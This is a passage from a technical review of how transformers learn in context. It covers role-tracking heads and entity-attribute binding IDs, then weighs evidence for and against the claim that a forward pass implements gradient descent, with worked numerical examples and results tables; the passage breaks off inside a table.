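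The small networks are therefore good evidence about when abstraction heads develop, but not about the two later stages. Li and Webb suspect that the later stages require a greater variety of rules, or more uncertainty about which rule applies, but they have not tested this.

They also found that the role mechanism doesn't depend on the parts of a transformer that seem best suited to it. A network with separate perceptron weights for each position reached a flip rate of 100%, as did one that used the same matrix for queries, keys and values. A third, which compared tokens with a small learned network instead of a dot product, averaged about 90%. Even a plain multilayer perceptron without attention reached 100% in all five runs, though it needed about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer.

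The result for the plain perceptron is weaker than it looks from the number alone. The perceptron combines all the tokens into one long vector, so Li and Webb could not change the state at the third token alone and had to add the difference to the whole vector. A flip shows that some direction in the network represents the rule for any tokens, but not that the network gives each token a role. Li and Webb do not settle how the perceptron carries out the task.

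### Roles as variables

Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that part of the residual stream can work like a variable in a computer program. A program might store a value under the name "previous" and use "previous" in a later line, whatever its value is. They find the same arrangement in the ordinary induction circuit, where the previous-token head writes to a subspace (a limited set of directions in the vector) and the induction head reads from it in the same way whatever it contains.

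Here, some heads store a value and others use it in a separate step. Millière and Buckner stress this separation because theorists of computation have treated it as essential to using variables.

The argument fits the circuit for ABA and ABB even better. Symbolic induction heads produce a role, and retrieval heads use that role to find the token that currently fills it. The model first computes where to find the answer and then fetches it, which programmers call indirection. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) reports a more literal case. A transformer trained to find the values of variables in 17-line programs learned to use its residual stream as addressable memory, with particular heads carrying information between lines.

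### Binding entities to attributes

A variable is useful only if the model keeps track of which value belongs to it. Suppose that, in a prompt, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To answer a question about Bob's city, a model must connect Bob with Thailand, not France. Researchers call this binding. These pairings can't come from the weights, because they are specific to the prompt.

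Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models mark each pair with a shared tag, which they call a binding ID. The model adds one vector to its representations of Alice and France, and another to those of Bob and Thailand. For an attribute a in pair k, this gives

representation = f(a) + b(k),

where f(a) depends only on the attribute and b(k) only on the pair. The names have a matching formula with their own tag vectors. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the attribute with the same tag.

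Feng and Steinhardt tested this in a LLaMA model with 30 billion weights by estimating the difference between the two tags and using it to swap them:

| Intervention | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of tags makes the model connect each person with the wrong country, and swapping both sets restores the original pairs. Accuracy stayed at 97% or higher when random vectors replaced the tags. Feng and Steinhardt found these tags, called binding IDs, in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families, and tags from one task worked in others. But they found a question-answering task in which a model used a different method.

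Li and Webb found similar mechanisms in small networks trained on pairs of arbitrary tokens. Swapping the tags always reversed the answer if tokens could serve as either entity or attribute, but did so only 44% of the time if each token had always been one or the other.

Later work shows that the tags are less reliable than these results suggest. Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, traced binding to a subspace that encodes the order of the entities and attributes, so a tag seems to mean roughly "first pair" or "second pair". Tags of this kind work well for two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of 20 groups and found that order controlled the answer only near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for about 20% of the answers of a Gemma-2 model with 2 billion weights.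 Many of the other answers came from groups close to the right one, as though the model represented position only approximately.

Models make up for this with two other kinds of pointer. When asked who loves pie, a model can look for the group that contains "pie", or it can use a pointer it formed earlier to the answer itself, such as "Ann". Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a mixture of all three methods in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. A formula combining the three methods predicted the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement. Like an induction head, the two additional methods can still work for any words, but they depend on which words are in the prompt as well as on their places in a structure.

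### Approximate and learned

One could therefore object that a model's roles are only approximately like variables. A variable in a program has the same name whatever its value, but the outputs of abstraction heads and symbolic induction heads also contain some information about the tokens. Yang and colleagues concluded in the first version of their paper that the model probably carries out "an approximate version of these computations". They leave the question open in the later version, because the classifier results suggest there is a subspace where the roles are much less mixed with information about the tokens.

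The imprecision may affect performance. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the heads' outputs matched the expected pattern of roles less closely when the model answered incorrectly. For symbolic induction heads, the correlation with that pattern was 0.63 on correct answers and 0.49 on errors. The mechanism may usually work but fail when information about particular tokens interferes, though the correlation doesn't establish the cause of the errors.

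Another objection is that the roles are learned, so nothing guarantees that they will accept any permitted value, as a programming language guarantees for its variables. Li and Webb's networks used roles where the training data made shortcuts difficult, and token associations where it made them easy. Al-Saeedi and Härmä (2025), in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, report that a two-layer transformer can learn an abstract template and complete it with new content. But they, like Li and Webb, trained their models on sequences built to follow such patterns.

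This objection doesn't undermine Millière and Buckner's argument, which concerns what a subspace does in a trained model, not where it came from. But the objection does limit how far one can generalise from a successful test. A model that handles roles correctly for one relation, or for tokens that appeared in many roles during training, may still rely on associations in other cases. Li and Webb's reversed test can detect this, but it requires knowing which roles each token filled in training, which is rarely possible for a large language model.

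## How a forward pass can carry out gradient descent

If a prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and then gives 3, the natural answer is 6. Because 6 appears nowhere in the prompt, neither an induction head, which copies tokens, nor a head that retrieves the token in a given role can supply it. The model needs to fit a rule to the examples and apply it to the new case. Several research groups have argued that a transformer can do this by running a standard learning algorithm during its forward pass, the single run through the layers that turns a prompt into a prediction.

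### Linear regression and gradient descent

Linear regression is a simple case of fitting a rule to examples. Each example pairs an input x with a label y, and the aim is to find a number w such that wx is close to y throughout. For N examples, a common measure of the misfit is half the average squared error:

L(w) = [(wx₁ − y₁)² + … + (wx_N − y_N)²] / 2N.

Gradient descent starts with a guess for w and repeatedly moves it in the direction that lowers L(w) fastest:

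new w = w − (η/N) · [(wx₁ − y₁)x₁ + … + (wx_N − y_N)x_N].

The learning rate η controls the size of each step. If it is too small, w approaches the best value slowly, and if it is too large, w overshoots it. When each input x is a list of numbers, w is a list of the same length and wx becomes the dot product of w and x.

Developers also use gradient descent to train the transformer itself, adjusting its weights over a huge number of prompts and then stopping. The proposal is that the trained transformer carries out a separate, much smaller gradient descent on the examples in each prompt. In this second process, w exists only implicitly in the vectors that the transformer computes.

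### Transformers trained only on random functions

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) introduced the setting that most of this research uses. The researchers trained transformers from scratch on numbers instead of text. For each prompt, a program picked a random function, applied it to random inputs and listed the resulting input-output pairs. The model had to predict each output from its input and the pairs before it.

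In the main experiment, the functions were linear, and w and each input were lists of 20 random numbers. The transformer had 12 layers and 9.5 million weights, and was trained on 32 million functions. The best possible method here is least squares, which chooses the w with the smallest squared error on the examples. Because the labels contained no noise, least squares finds w exactly from 20 examples. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

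The model could not have done this by recalling a function from training. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among 32 million training functions would give an error of about 0.2. They also trained a model on only 10,000 functions, and it did almost as well as the original, although the best match would then give an error of about 0.5. Models trained on far fewer functions can behave differently. The model was also not averaging the labels of nearby examples. When all the example inputs came from one region and the new input from another, its error after 40 examples was only 0.004.

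Other models learned more complicated functions. One matched Lasso, a standard method for problems in which only a few of the inputs matter. Another, trained on functions produced by small neural networks, did as well as a network of the same kind fitted to the 100 examples in the prompt. On decision trees, a transformer reached an error of 0.12 after 100 examples, compared with 0.62 for the widely used method XGBoost. These trees depend only on the signs of the inputs, and XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when it was given only the signs.

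These results show that the models' predictions resemble those of good algorithms, but the claim that transformers learn by gradient descent usually means more. It may mean that a transformer with suitable weights can carry out gradient descent, which can be proved by constructing the weights. Or it may mean that training finds such weights, which requires looking inside trained models. Comparing predictions is easier but gives weaker evidence, because different algorithms can make the same predictions. On linear problems, for example, gradient descent gives the same answer as least squares if it starts from zero and runs long enough at a suitable rate.

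### One step in one attention layer

A single attention layer can take one step of gradient descent, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023). If w starts at zero, every wxᵢ is zero, and the update reduces to

w = (η/N) · (y₁x₁ + … + y_Nx_N).

The prediction for a new input x is then

prediction = (η/N) · [y₁(x₁·x) + … + y_N(x_N·x)].

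The construction uses linear self-attention, which is attention without the softmax step. Such a head multiplies each value by its raw score and adds up the results. Suppose an example's key represents its input, its value represents its label, and the query represents the new input. The score for example i is then xᵢ·x, so the head outputs the sum in square brackets. The head's final matrix can supply the factor η/N.

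With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a learning rate of 0.4 and a new input of 3, gradient descent gives w = 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, and so predicts 6. The attention head never computes w, but it reaches the same answer:

| Example | Score (input × 3) | Label | Score × label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| (2, 4) | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Sum | | | 30 |

Multiplying 30 by 0.4/2 gives 6.

In the full construction, each token holds an input and its label, and the new case starts with a label of 0. The values carry a minus sign, so the layer subtracts its predictions from the labels. The layer turns (1, 2) into (1, 0), (2, 4) into (2, 0) and (3, 0) into (3, −6), and a final matrix reverses the sign of the −6 to give the prediction, 6.

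Each example's label now contains only the part that w does not yet explain, so the next layer can take another step by applying the same operation to the updated tokens. With a learning rate of 0.2, one layer would predict 3, two layers 4.5 and three layers 5.25, halving the remaining error each time. The layers change the data instead of updating w as ordinary gradient descent does, but the effect on the prediction is the same.

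### A learning rate fixed by training

The same layer fails on the pairs (2, 4) and (4, 8). The true slope is still 2, but one step with a learning rate of 0.4 gives w = 0.2 × (4 × 2 + 8 × 4) = 8, so the layer predicts 24 for an input of 3. More layers with the same rate would increase the error, taking w from 8 to −16 and then to 56.

A single step finds the right slope only if the learning rate is one divided by the average squared input, which is 0.4 for the first prompt and 0.1 for the second. The layer can't switch between them, because the rate is part of its fixed weights. Training can only set the rate to suit prompts typical of the training distribution.

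Trained models are sensitive to the scale of their inputs too. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear self-attention layer on inputs between −1 and 1. On larger inputs its loss rose quickly, as did the loss of ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate chosen for the original range. When Garg and colleagues tripled the inputs to their much deeper model, its error after 40 examples rose from 0.0006 to 0.58. Dividing the inputs by three raised it to 0.30, while tripling w raised it only to 0.028. Least squares would have made no error in any of these cases, so the model's close match to it did not extend to unfamiliar inputs.

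### A similarity-weighted sum of labels

We can also interpret the one-step formula without reference to learning, as a sum of the labels in the prompt, each weighted by how similar its example is to the new input. The dot product xᵢ·x roughly measures this similarity. It is larger when the two inputs point in the same direction, though it also grows with their size. In the worked example, the labels 2 and 4 have weights of 0.6 and 1.2, so the prediction is 0.6 × 2 + 1.2 × 4 = 6. The weights do not have to sum to one, so the prediction can be larger than either label.

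Von Oswald and colleagues point out that a single step of gradient descent is equivalent to kernel smoothing, a statistical method that predicts from similar examples. This is a kind of retrieval, but the examples come from the prompt, and the model has stored only the procedure for comparing and adding.

The researchers consider this reading too limited for deeper models, in which later layers work on what earlier ones left unexplained. For linear regression, the prediction after several steps is still a weighted sum of the original labels, but each label's weight now depends on all the inputs in the prompt, not just on how similar its own example is to the new case. Several near-identical examples therefore don't necessarily dominate the prediction, as they would if similarity alone set the weights.

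### What single layers learn

To test whether training produces this construction, von Oswald and colleagues trained one layer of linear self-attention on random problems with ten examples and ten numbers per input. They compared the trained layer with a hand-built layer that takes one step of gradient descent at the best learning rate.

On 10,000 new problems, the trained and constructed layers made almost identical predictions, and their predictions changed in almost the same way when the new input changed. More importantly, the trained weights closely resembled the constructed ones after the researchers corrected for differences in scale. They made this correction because a layer's output stays the same if one weight matrix is multiplied by some factor and another is divided by it. A layer built from the average of the two sets of weights performed just as well. This is strong evidence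 that training found the algorithm, at least for this very small model.

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) explains why. It proves that, for one layer of linear self-attention and random linear problems, the weights with the lowest possible average loss carry out a single step of preconditioned gradient descent. Preconditioning means using different step sizes in different directions. If the inputs vary independently along d directions with variances λ₁ to λ_d, and the prompt has N examples, the best step size in direction i is

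1 / [λᵢ(N + 1)/N + (λ₁ + … + λ_d)/N].

For two directions with variances 4 and 1, the step sizes are about 0.20 and 0.63 with ten examples, and approach 0.25 and 1 as the number of examples grows. The layer takes smaller steps when it has few examples, which tends to limit the effect of an unrepresentative sample. If all the variances are equal, the layer performs ordinary gradient descent, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction.

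Ahn and colleagues cite a later proof by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett that training reaches the best weights in this one-layer setting. A proof about which weights are best does not show this by itself. The step sizes still depend on the training distribution rather than the individual prompt, so this kind of preconditioning does not fix the failure on (2, 4) and (4, 8).

Real transformers use softmax, which makes the match less exact. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax head could not equal one step of gradient descent. For a small score s, exp(s) is roughly 1 + s, so every label's weight includes an unwanted constant. A second head can subtract most of that constant. When they trained a layer with two softmax heads, its weights showed this cancellation and its predictions came much closer to those of gradient descent, though its loss still tended to be higher. Adding layer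 normalisation also worsened the match.

### What deeper models do

A model with several layers could repeat the same step in each of them, but von Oswald and colleagues found that trained models usually did better than that. A five-layer model had a lower loss than five steps of ordinary gradient descent. Its behaviour closely matched a variant that they call GD++, in which each layer changes the inputs as well as the labels:

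new xⱼ = xⱼ − γ · [x₁(x₁·xⱼ) + … + x_N(x_N·xⱼ)].

This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. Suppose the squared inputs add up to 4 in one direction and 1 in another. With γ = 0.1, the sums become 1.44 and 0.81, so their ratio falls from 4 to about 1.8. One learning rate then suits both directions better, so gradient descent needs fewer steps.

The weights of a model that applied the same layer twice again matched the construction. Averaging the five-layer model's weights with the constructed ones raised the loss, so the evidence that it runs GD++ comes mainly from its predictions. Ahn and colleagues provide some theoretical support. They prove that certain weights make a multi-layer model carry out preconditioned gradient descent, which is GD++ when the variances are equal. They also prove that these weights are critical points, where small changes have no first-order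 effect on the average loss. Training can settle at a critical point, but other weights may give a lower loss. In their experiments with three layers, the trained weights had the predicted structure, and the loss at these points was close to zero.

GD++ goes a small way towards higher-order methods, which use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Newton's method, the best known of these, divides the slope by the curvature to set its step. For the pairs (2, 4) and (4, 8), the slope of the loss at w = 0 is −20 and its curvature is 10, so a single step gives the correct w of 2 without a preset learning rate. When the inputs are vectors, the curvature is a matrix, and Newton's method multiplies the slope by its inverse. Von Oswald and colleagues note that the change GD++ makes to the inputs resembles the first terms of a series that approximates this inverse.

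Multilayer perceptrons let a transformer fit curves as well as straight lines. If a perceptron first turns each input into a list of suitable features, an attention layer can take a gradient step for a linear model of those features. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such a transformer to predict points on sine waves from ten examples. It closely matched a neural network they had trained so that one gradient step on its last layer would fit each new wave.

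### Ridge regression and least squares

Other algorithms can also fit inside a transformer. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that a fixed number of layers can take one step of gradient descent on a single example. They also proved that a fixed number of layers can add one example to a ridge regression solution. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty λw² on large values of w. For single-number inputs, it gives

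w = (x₁y₁ + … + x_Ny_N) / (x₁² + … + x_N² + λ).

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), w is 2 when λ is 0, 1.67 when λ is 1, and 1 when λ is 5. The penalty makes the answer too small here, but it helps when the labels are noisy. If the noise and the true w both come from normal distributions centred on zero, the best λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of w.

Akyürek and colleagues then compared trained transformers with these algorithms. On noise-free problems with eight numbers per input, a 16-layer model's predictions almost matched those of least squares. With fewer than eight examples, many values of w fit perfectly. Least squares conventionally uses the smallest of these, and the model's predictions corresponded to that one too. With noisy labels, the model's predictions were closest to those of ridge regression, and at every noise level tested, the λ that gave the closest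 match was the theoretically optimal one.

The procedure that a model matched best also depended on its number of layers. Models with one layer were closest to a single step of gradient descent, although the match was poor. Those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. A similar progression might appear if all the models used gradient descent and the deeper ones took more steps, because gradient descent that starts from zero and stops early gives values of w that are too small, much as ridge regression does.

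Akyürek and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to read quantities from the models' internal vectors. The probes could recover the sum of each label times its input at around layer 7, and the least-squares value of w at around layer 12. Both gradient descent and ridge regression start from that sum, so the order makes sense, but we can't tell from this result which of them the model used. Nonlinear probes also worked better than linear ones, whereas the theoretical constructions store these quantities in a simpler form.

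The trained models were also more compact than the ridge regression construction. The construction uses vectors whose size grows with the square of the number of values in each input. The trained models came close to ridge regression with vectors of only 16 numbers for inputs of eight values, and 32 numbers for inputs of 16. Training therefore seems to have found a different solution from the published construction, even where the predictions were similar.

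A transformer may also be able to choose between algorithms. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai et al., 2023) reports that a transformer can implement least squares, ridge regression and Lasso, and can pick the strength of the ridge penalty by validation error (summarised in Hagiwara, 2026, *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*). To do this, it fits the rule to some of the examples with several penalties and keeps the fit that best predicts the rest. Such a model could adapt to the amount of noise in each prompt instead of using one setting for all prompts.

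### Exact solutions and classification

The exact least squares formula for a straight line requires division, but linear self-attention only multiplies and adds. Akyürek and colleagues had solved this problem in their ridge regression construction with layer normalisation, which divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries. Hagiwara applied the same idea to straight lines, first in a paper that gave an approximate version for long prompts. A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026), removed the need for long prompts by excluding the new case from the sums.

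For a line that need not pass through zero, the prediction for a new input x is

average y + (C/V) · (x − average x),

where V is the variance of the inputs and C is their covariance with the labels, a measure of how much the two rise and fall together. In Hagiwara's construction, the first layer subtracts the averages. The second layer computes V and C and writes V and −V into two of the vector's four entries. These are far larger than the other two, so the standard deviation is nearly proportional to V, and layer normalisation divides C by it.

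In the follow-up study, Hagiwara trained ten models of this size and checked whether the standard deviation in the second layer tracked V. The correlation between their reciprocals was above 0.9 in two of the ten. Closer analysis of one of these two showed that its output combined the terms of the exact formula in almost the right proportions. Most of the other models were also accurate, so training must have found other solutions.

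The same study shows that predictions alone reveal little about which algorithm a model uses. The model Hagiwara analysed had an average squared error of 0.000058. Four steps of gradient descent with a well-chosen learning rate had an error of 0.000061, though gradient descent started with the averages and had only the slope to find. The model's size is better evidence against gradient descent, because two layers are probably too few for four steps. The setting also favoured the exact formula, since Hagiwara trained the models to reproduce least-squares answers and penalised large output weights.

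*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) covers classification, where each label is either 1 or −1. The aim is to find a vector w such that w·x has the same sign as the label. Writing zᵢ for yᵢxᵢ, an example is on the correct side when w·zᵢ is positive. The loss that Zhang and Cao use adds up exp(−w·zᵢ) over the examples, so mistakes cost the most. (They call this logistic regression, following a loose convention, though the usual logistic loss is slightly different.) Normalised gradient descent divides the gradient by the loss, which gives

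new w = w + η · [exp(−w·z₁)z₁ + … + exp(−w·z_N)z_N] / [exp(−w·z₁) + … + exp(−w·z_N)].

The fraction is exactly what a softmax head computes if it gives example i a score of −w·zᵢ and uses zᵢ as the value. Softmax makes gradient descent for regression harder to implement, but here it computes the weights in the fraction. If w·z is 2 for one example and 0 for another, the head gives them 12% and 88% of its attention, so the example that w handles less well has more influence.

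Each layer of Zhang and Cao's model takes one such step, and the model outputs w itself instead of a label. They also prove that training a single layer leads to the required weights, after which the same layer can run repeatedly. This is a stronger result than a construction alone. But the layer was trained to match the result of one step of ordinary gradient descent, so the proof does not show that a model would discover the method just by learning to predict labels.

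### Induction heads as a special case

Von Oswald and colleagues' construction needs each token to contain both an input and its label. In text, and in Garg and colleagues' prompts, these are separate tokens, so an earlier layer has to combine them. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that one attention layer can do this by copying each label into its input's token.

They then trained a two-layer model on prompts that put inputs and their labels in separate tokens. Its loss eventually matched that of one step of gradient descent, not two. Shortly before it reached that level, the first layer's output at each token began to depend strongly on the next token, but not on the others. This suggests that the first layer copied the labels and the second took the gradient step. Training took about ten times as long as with combined tokens, and it worked only when the first layer used softmax.

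An induction circuit has a similar layout, in which one head combines neighbouring tokens and a later head compares them with the current token. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore suggest that induction heads could be a special case of in-context gradient descent, where each token is an input and the next token is its label.

If each token is represented by a vector with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else, the dot product of two tokens is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. In "K7 Q2 M5 K7", the examples are K7 followed by Q2, Q2 followed by M5, and M5 followed by K7. For a new input of K7, the one-step formula gives Q2 a score of η/3 and every other token a score of 0. If K7 had occurred many times with different successors, each successor's score would be proportional to how often it had followed K7. Induction heads do the same counting on Markov chains.

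The calculation shows that one can describe an induction head as taking a step of gradient descent, but the description adds little. When w starts at zero, the first step has no predictions to correct, so it only adds up labels according to how well their inputs match, as a lookup would. Gradient descent starts to differ from a lookup at the second step, when it adjusts w to correct the first step's errors. The multi-layer regression models seem to make such corrections, but an induction head does not.

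## Whether gradient descent describes language models trained on text

The transformers in the regression studies trained on prompts made up entirely of worked examples. Language models train on ordinary text, which rarely takes that form, so they may learn from a prompt in some other way. Some researchers have still argued that a few examples in a prompt change a language model much as further training on the same examples would. This is a stronger claim than the one about regression, and the evidence first offered for it has held up poorly.

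### Prompting as implicit fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on a particular task, which changes its weights. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, proposed that few-shot prompting is "implicit finetuning". Their argument starts with a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W₀. If gradient descent trains this layer on inputs x₁ to x_N, each input adds the product of an error signal eᵢ and xᵢ to the matrix. The output for a new input is then

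(W₀ + ΔW)x = W₀x + e₁(x₁·x) + … + e_N(x_N·x).

The added terms have the same form as linear self-attention, with x as the query, the earlier inputs as keys and the error signals as values. Conversely, attention to the examples in a prompt has the same effect as adding some ΔW to a matrix. Dai and colleagues therefore call the values "meta-gradients".

The derivation leaves out softmax and doesn't specify what the values represent. In gradient descent, eᵢ depends on the layer's error on example i, but in attention, the value is whatever the head's value matrix produces, which need not be an error. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction takes a real gradient step only because they chose weights that turn the values into errors.

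Dai and colleagues also compared the two procedures in practice, using GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights and up to 32 examples from each of six classification tasks. They fine-tuned only the key and value matrices, taking one training step per example, in the order the examples appeared in the prompt. Some of their measures use cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

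| Measure | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases corrected by fine-tuning that prompting also got right | 85.6% | 89.4% |
| Similarity between the changes that prompting and fine-tuning made to attention outputs | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| The same, with random changes in place of fine-tuning | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Similarity between attention scores in the prompted and fine-tuned models | 0.44 | 0.43 |
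| The same, with the original model in place of the fine-tuned one | 0.34 | 0.36 |

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because prompting was often right anyway. On one set of film reviews, the smaller model, when prompted, correctly labelled 92.7% of all cases and 91.8% of those that fine-tuning had corrected. On a harder task with five ratings, it correctly labelled 45.0% of all cases and 66.7% of those that fine-tuning had corrected. That shows some overlap beyond general accuracy, though fine-tuning may simply have corrected the easier cases. Fine-tuning reached only 73.9% accuracy on the first task, and it is hard to see why prompting would work so much better if the two were the same process.

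### High similarity in untrained models

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) applied similar measures to a model with random weights. Such a model cannot learn from examples in its prompt, so any similarity to fine-tuning must have another cause. Across five tasks, the changes in attention outputs had an average similarity of 0.09 in both the trained and the untrained model. For changes in attention scores, the average was 0.22 in the trained model and 0.15 in the untrained one. Most of the apparent match therefore requires no training.

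They also found that the measure Dai and colleagues used to compare attention outputs can make unrelated changes look similar. It rescaled each output to a length of one before subtracting the output for a prompt without examples. Let z be the output without examples, and suppose that prompting and fine-tuning add unrelated vectors r and r′, each √3 times as long as z and at right angles to it and to each other. The new outputs, z + r and z + r′, are both twice as long as z. After rescaling and subtraction, the two changes point along r − z and r′ − z. Because both contain −z, their cosine similarity is 1/4, higher than either of the original scores. Without the rescaling, the smaller model's score fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

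Deutch and colleagues point to a more basic difference, which they call layer causality. When a model processes a prompt, each layer can use only what earlier layers computed. In ordinary fine-tuning, the change to a layer also depends on later layers, because the output error passes back through them. They tried a variant of gradient descent in which each layer predicts the next token and learns from its own error. Similarity to in-context learning rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for changes in attention scores. The scores are still low, but the increase suggests that an algorithm closer to what a forward pass can do might fit better.

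Their criticism applies to the claim that prompting works like fine-tuning the model's own weights. In the regression studies, gradient descent adjusts only the small implicit model w. A language model could adjust an implicit model in this way without resembling a fine-tuned version of itself.

### What the regression studies assumed

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, questioned whether even the smaller claim extends to language models. They distinguish the hypothesis that some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent on a given task from a second hypothesis, that the equivalence holds for any weights produced by training on text and for any well-defined task. The constructions prove cases of the first hypothesis. Shen and colleagues argue that these proofs offer little support for the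 second, though they concede that it may be too strong to be reasonable.

The first objection is that training on worked examples directly rewards a model for learning from them and leads it to expect prompts in that format. Training on text doesn't directly reward learning from examples. We therefore can't use the regression results to determine which algorithm training on text produces, although the objection doesn't show that the algorithm is different.

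The second objection is that the constructed weights look nothing like those of real language models. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the query and key matrices have ones along part of the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. If inputs and labels each took up 4,096 numbers, the size of a token's vector in LLaMA-7B, each matrix would have 8,192 rows and columns but only 4,096 nonzero entries, so more than 99.99% of its entries would be zero. Shen and colleagues counted the near-zero weights in LLaMA-7B and found a far smaller share.

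This is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests, because the number of zeros depends on the coordinates. If we rotate all the vectors in a network and adjust its matrices to match, the network computes the same thing, but the zeros disappear. Training doesn't favor the coordinates that make a construction easy to read. A better test would measure structure that survives such a rotation.

A related objection is that the construction divides by the number of examples, which is fixed in the weights even though prompts vary in length. This is mainly a problem for linear attention, since softmax attention averages over any number of examples. Shen and colleagues also followed GPT-J, an open language model, through part of its training. Its ability to classify news from examples hardly changed while its weights kept changing, so one particular set of weights cannot be the whole explanation,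 although many sets of weights can carry out the same algorithm.

### The order of the examples

Shen and colleagues have another argument that does not depend on what the weights look like:

1. If in-context learning is equivalent to some algorithm, then prompting a model with examples must give the same output as running the algorithm on those examples and then asking the question alone.
2. Reordering the examples must therefore change both outputs by the same amount.
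3. Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples before each step, so their order makes no difference.
4. Reordering the examples in a prompt does change a language model's output.
5. In-context learning in language models is therefore not equivalent to full-batch gradient descent.

The argument is valid, and it applies whether the algorithm adjusts the whole model or a small model inside it. The fourth premise has good experimental support. But the conclusion covers only algorithms that ignore order, and many versions of gradient descent are sensitive to it.

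Online gradient descent, for example, takes a step after each example. Suppose w starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the examples are (1, 2) and (1, 4). The first example moves w to 1 and the second moves it to 2.5. In the opposite order, the first step moves w to 2, and w stays there because it already fits the remaining example. A full-batch step gives 1.5 in either order. Akyürek and colleagues' construction handles one example at a time, so the argument does not apply to it, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. The argument also does not apply to the fine-tuning that Dai and colleagues used.

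A model that reads from left to right could also perform gradient descent and still be sensitive to order. The vectors at each example can depend only on what came before, so a later layer would be correcting errors that an earlier layer had calculated from different numbers of examples. With this restriction, even von Oswald and colleagues' construction becomes sensitive to order once it has several layers. The argument from order sensitivity also rules out only exact equivalence, so a model that ran full-batch gradient descent imperfectly could be sensitive to order too.

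Shen and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They gave LLaMA-7B eight news examples in ten orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied significantly more with prompting than with fine-tuning by stochastic gradient descent or Adam, two methods whose results can depend on order. How much order affects these methods depends on their settings, however. With a learning rate of 0.1 in the example above, the two orders give 0.58 and 0.56, much closer than 2.5 and 2. Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA's own weights, so their test provides little evidence about a small model inside the forward pass.

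### Prompting and fine-tuning LLaMA-7B

The same study compared the outputs of prompting and fine-tuning more broadly. Shen and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B, a model Meta released in 2023, with one to eight examples of each of four classification tasks. They then fine-tuned it on the same examples for 200 passes, at four learning rates. In some runs they changed all the weights, and in others only the value matrix of one middle or late layer, where the earlier theories suggested an internal model might be.

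Prompting was usually more accurate and improved faster as they added examples. Fine-tuning on eight examples did badly, but it improved with many more:

| Task | Fine-tuned on 8 examples | Fine-tuned on 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 42% | 69% |
| Inference (CB) | 39% | 72% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 49% | 75% |
| Inference (RTE) | 36% | 65% |

An answer counted as correct only if the right label was the most likely token in the whole vocabulary, so some scores are lower than random guessing among the labels would give. Shen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning overfits such small samples, whereas prompting may let the model recognise the task and use what it has already learned about it.

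They also compared the ten most likely tokens under each procedure. Prompting and fine-tuning shared fewer of these tokens than two prompts with the same examples in a different order did. But most pairs of fine-tuned models that differed in learning rate or length of training also shared few of them. Since two runs of gradient descent can disagree by this measure, disagreement with prompting is poor evidence against gradient descent in general. The experiment does show that ordinary fine-tuning is a bad model of what LLaMA-7B did with a prompt.

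### Context as a change of weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves an exact connection between prompts and weights in a single transformer block, which is an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron. If the context is removed, a particular change to the perceptron's first matrix keeps the block's output the same.

Let a be the output of the attention layer at the current token without the context, and let c be its output with the context. If W is the perceptron's first matrix, the required change is

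ΔW = W(c − a)aᵀ / |a|²,

where |a|² is the sum of the squared entries of a. Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(c − a), so (W + ΔW)a equals Wc. The rest of the perceptron then receives the same input as before and produces the same output.

For example, let a be (1, 1) and c be (3, 1), and let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1). The context has changed the attention output by (2, 0), and W turns this difference into (2, 6). The formula gives:

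| | First row | Second row | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original matrix W, with context | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | Wc = (5, 10) |
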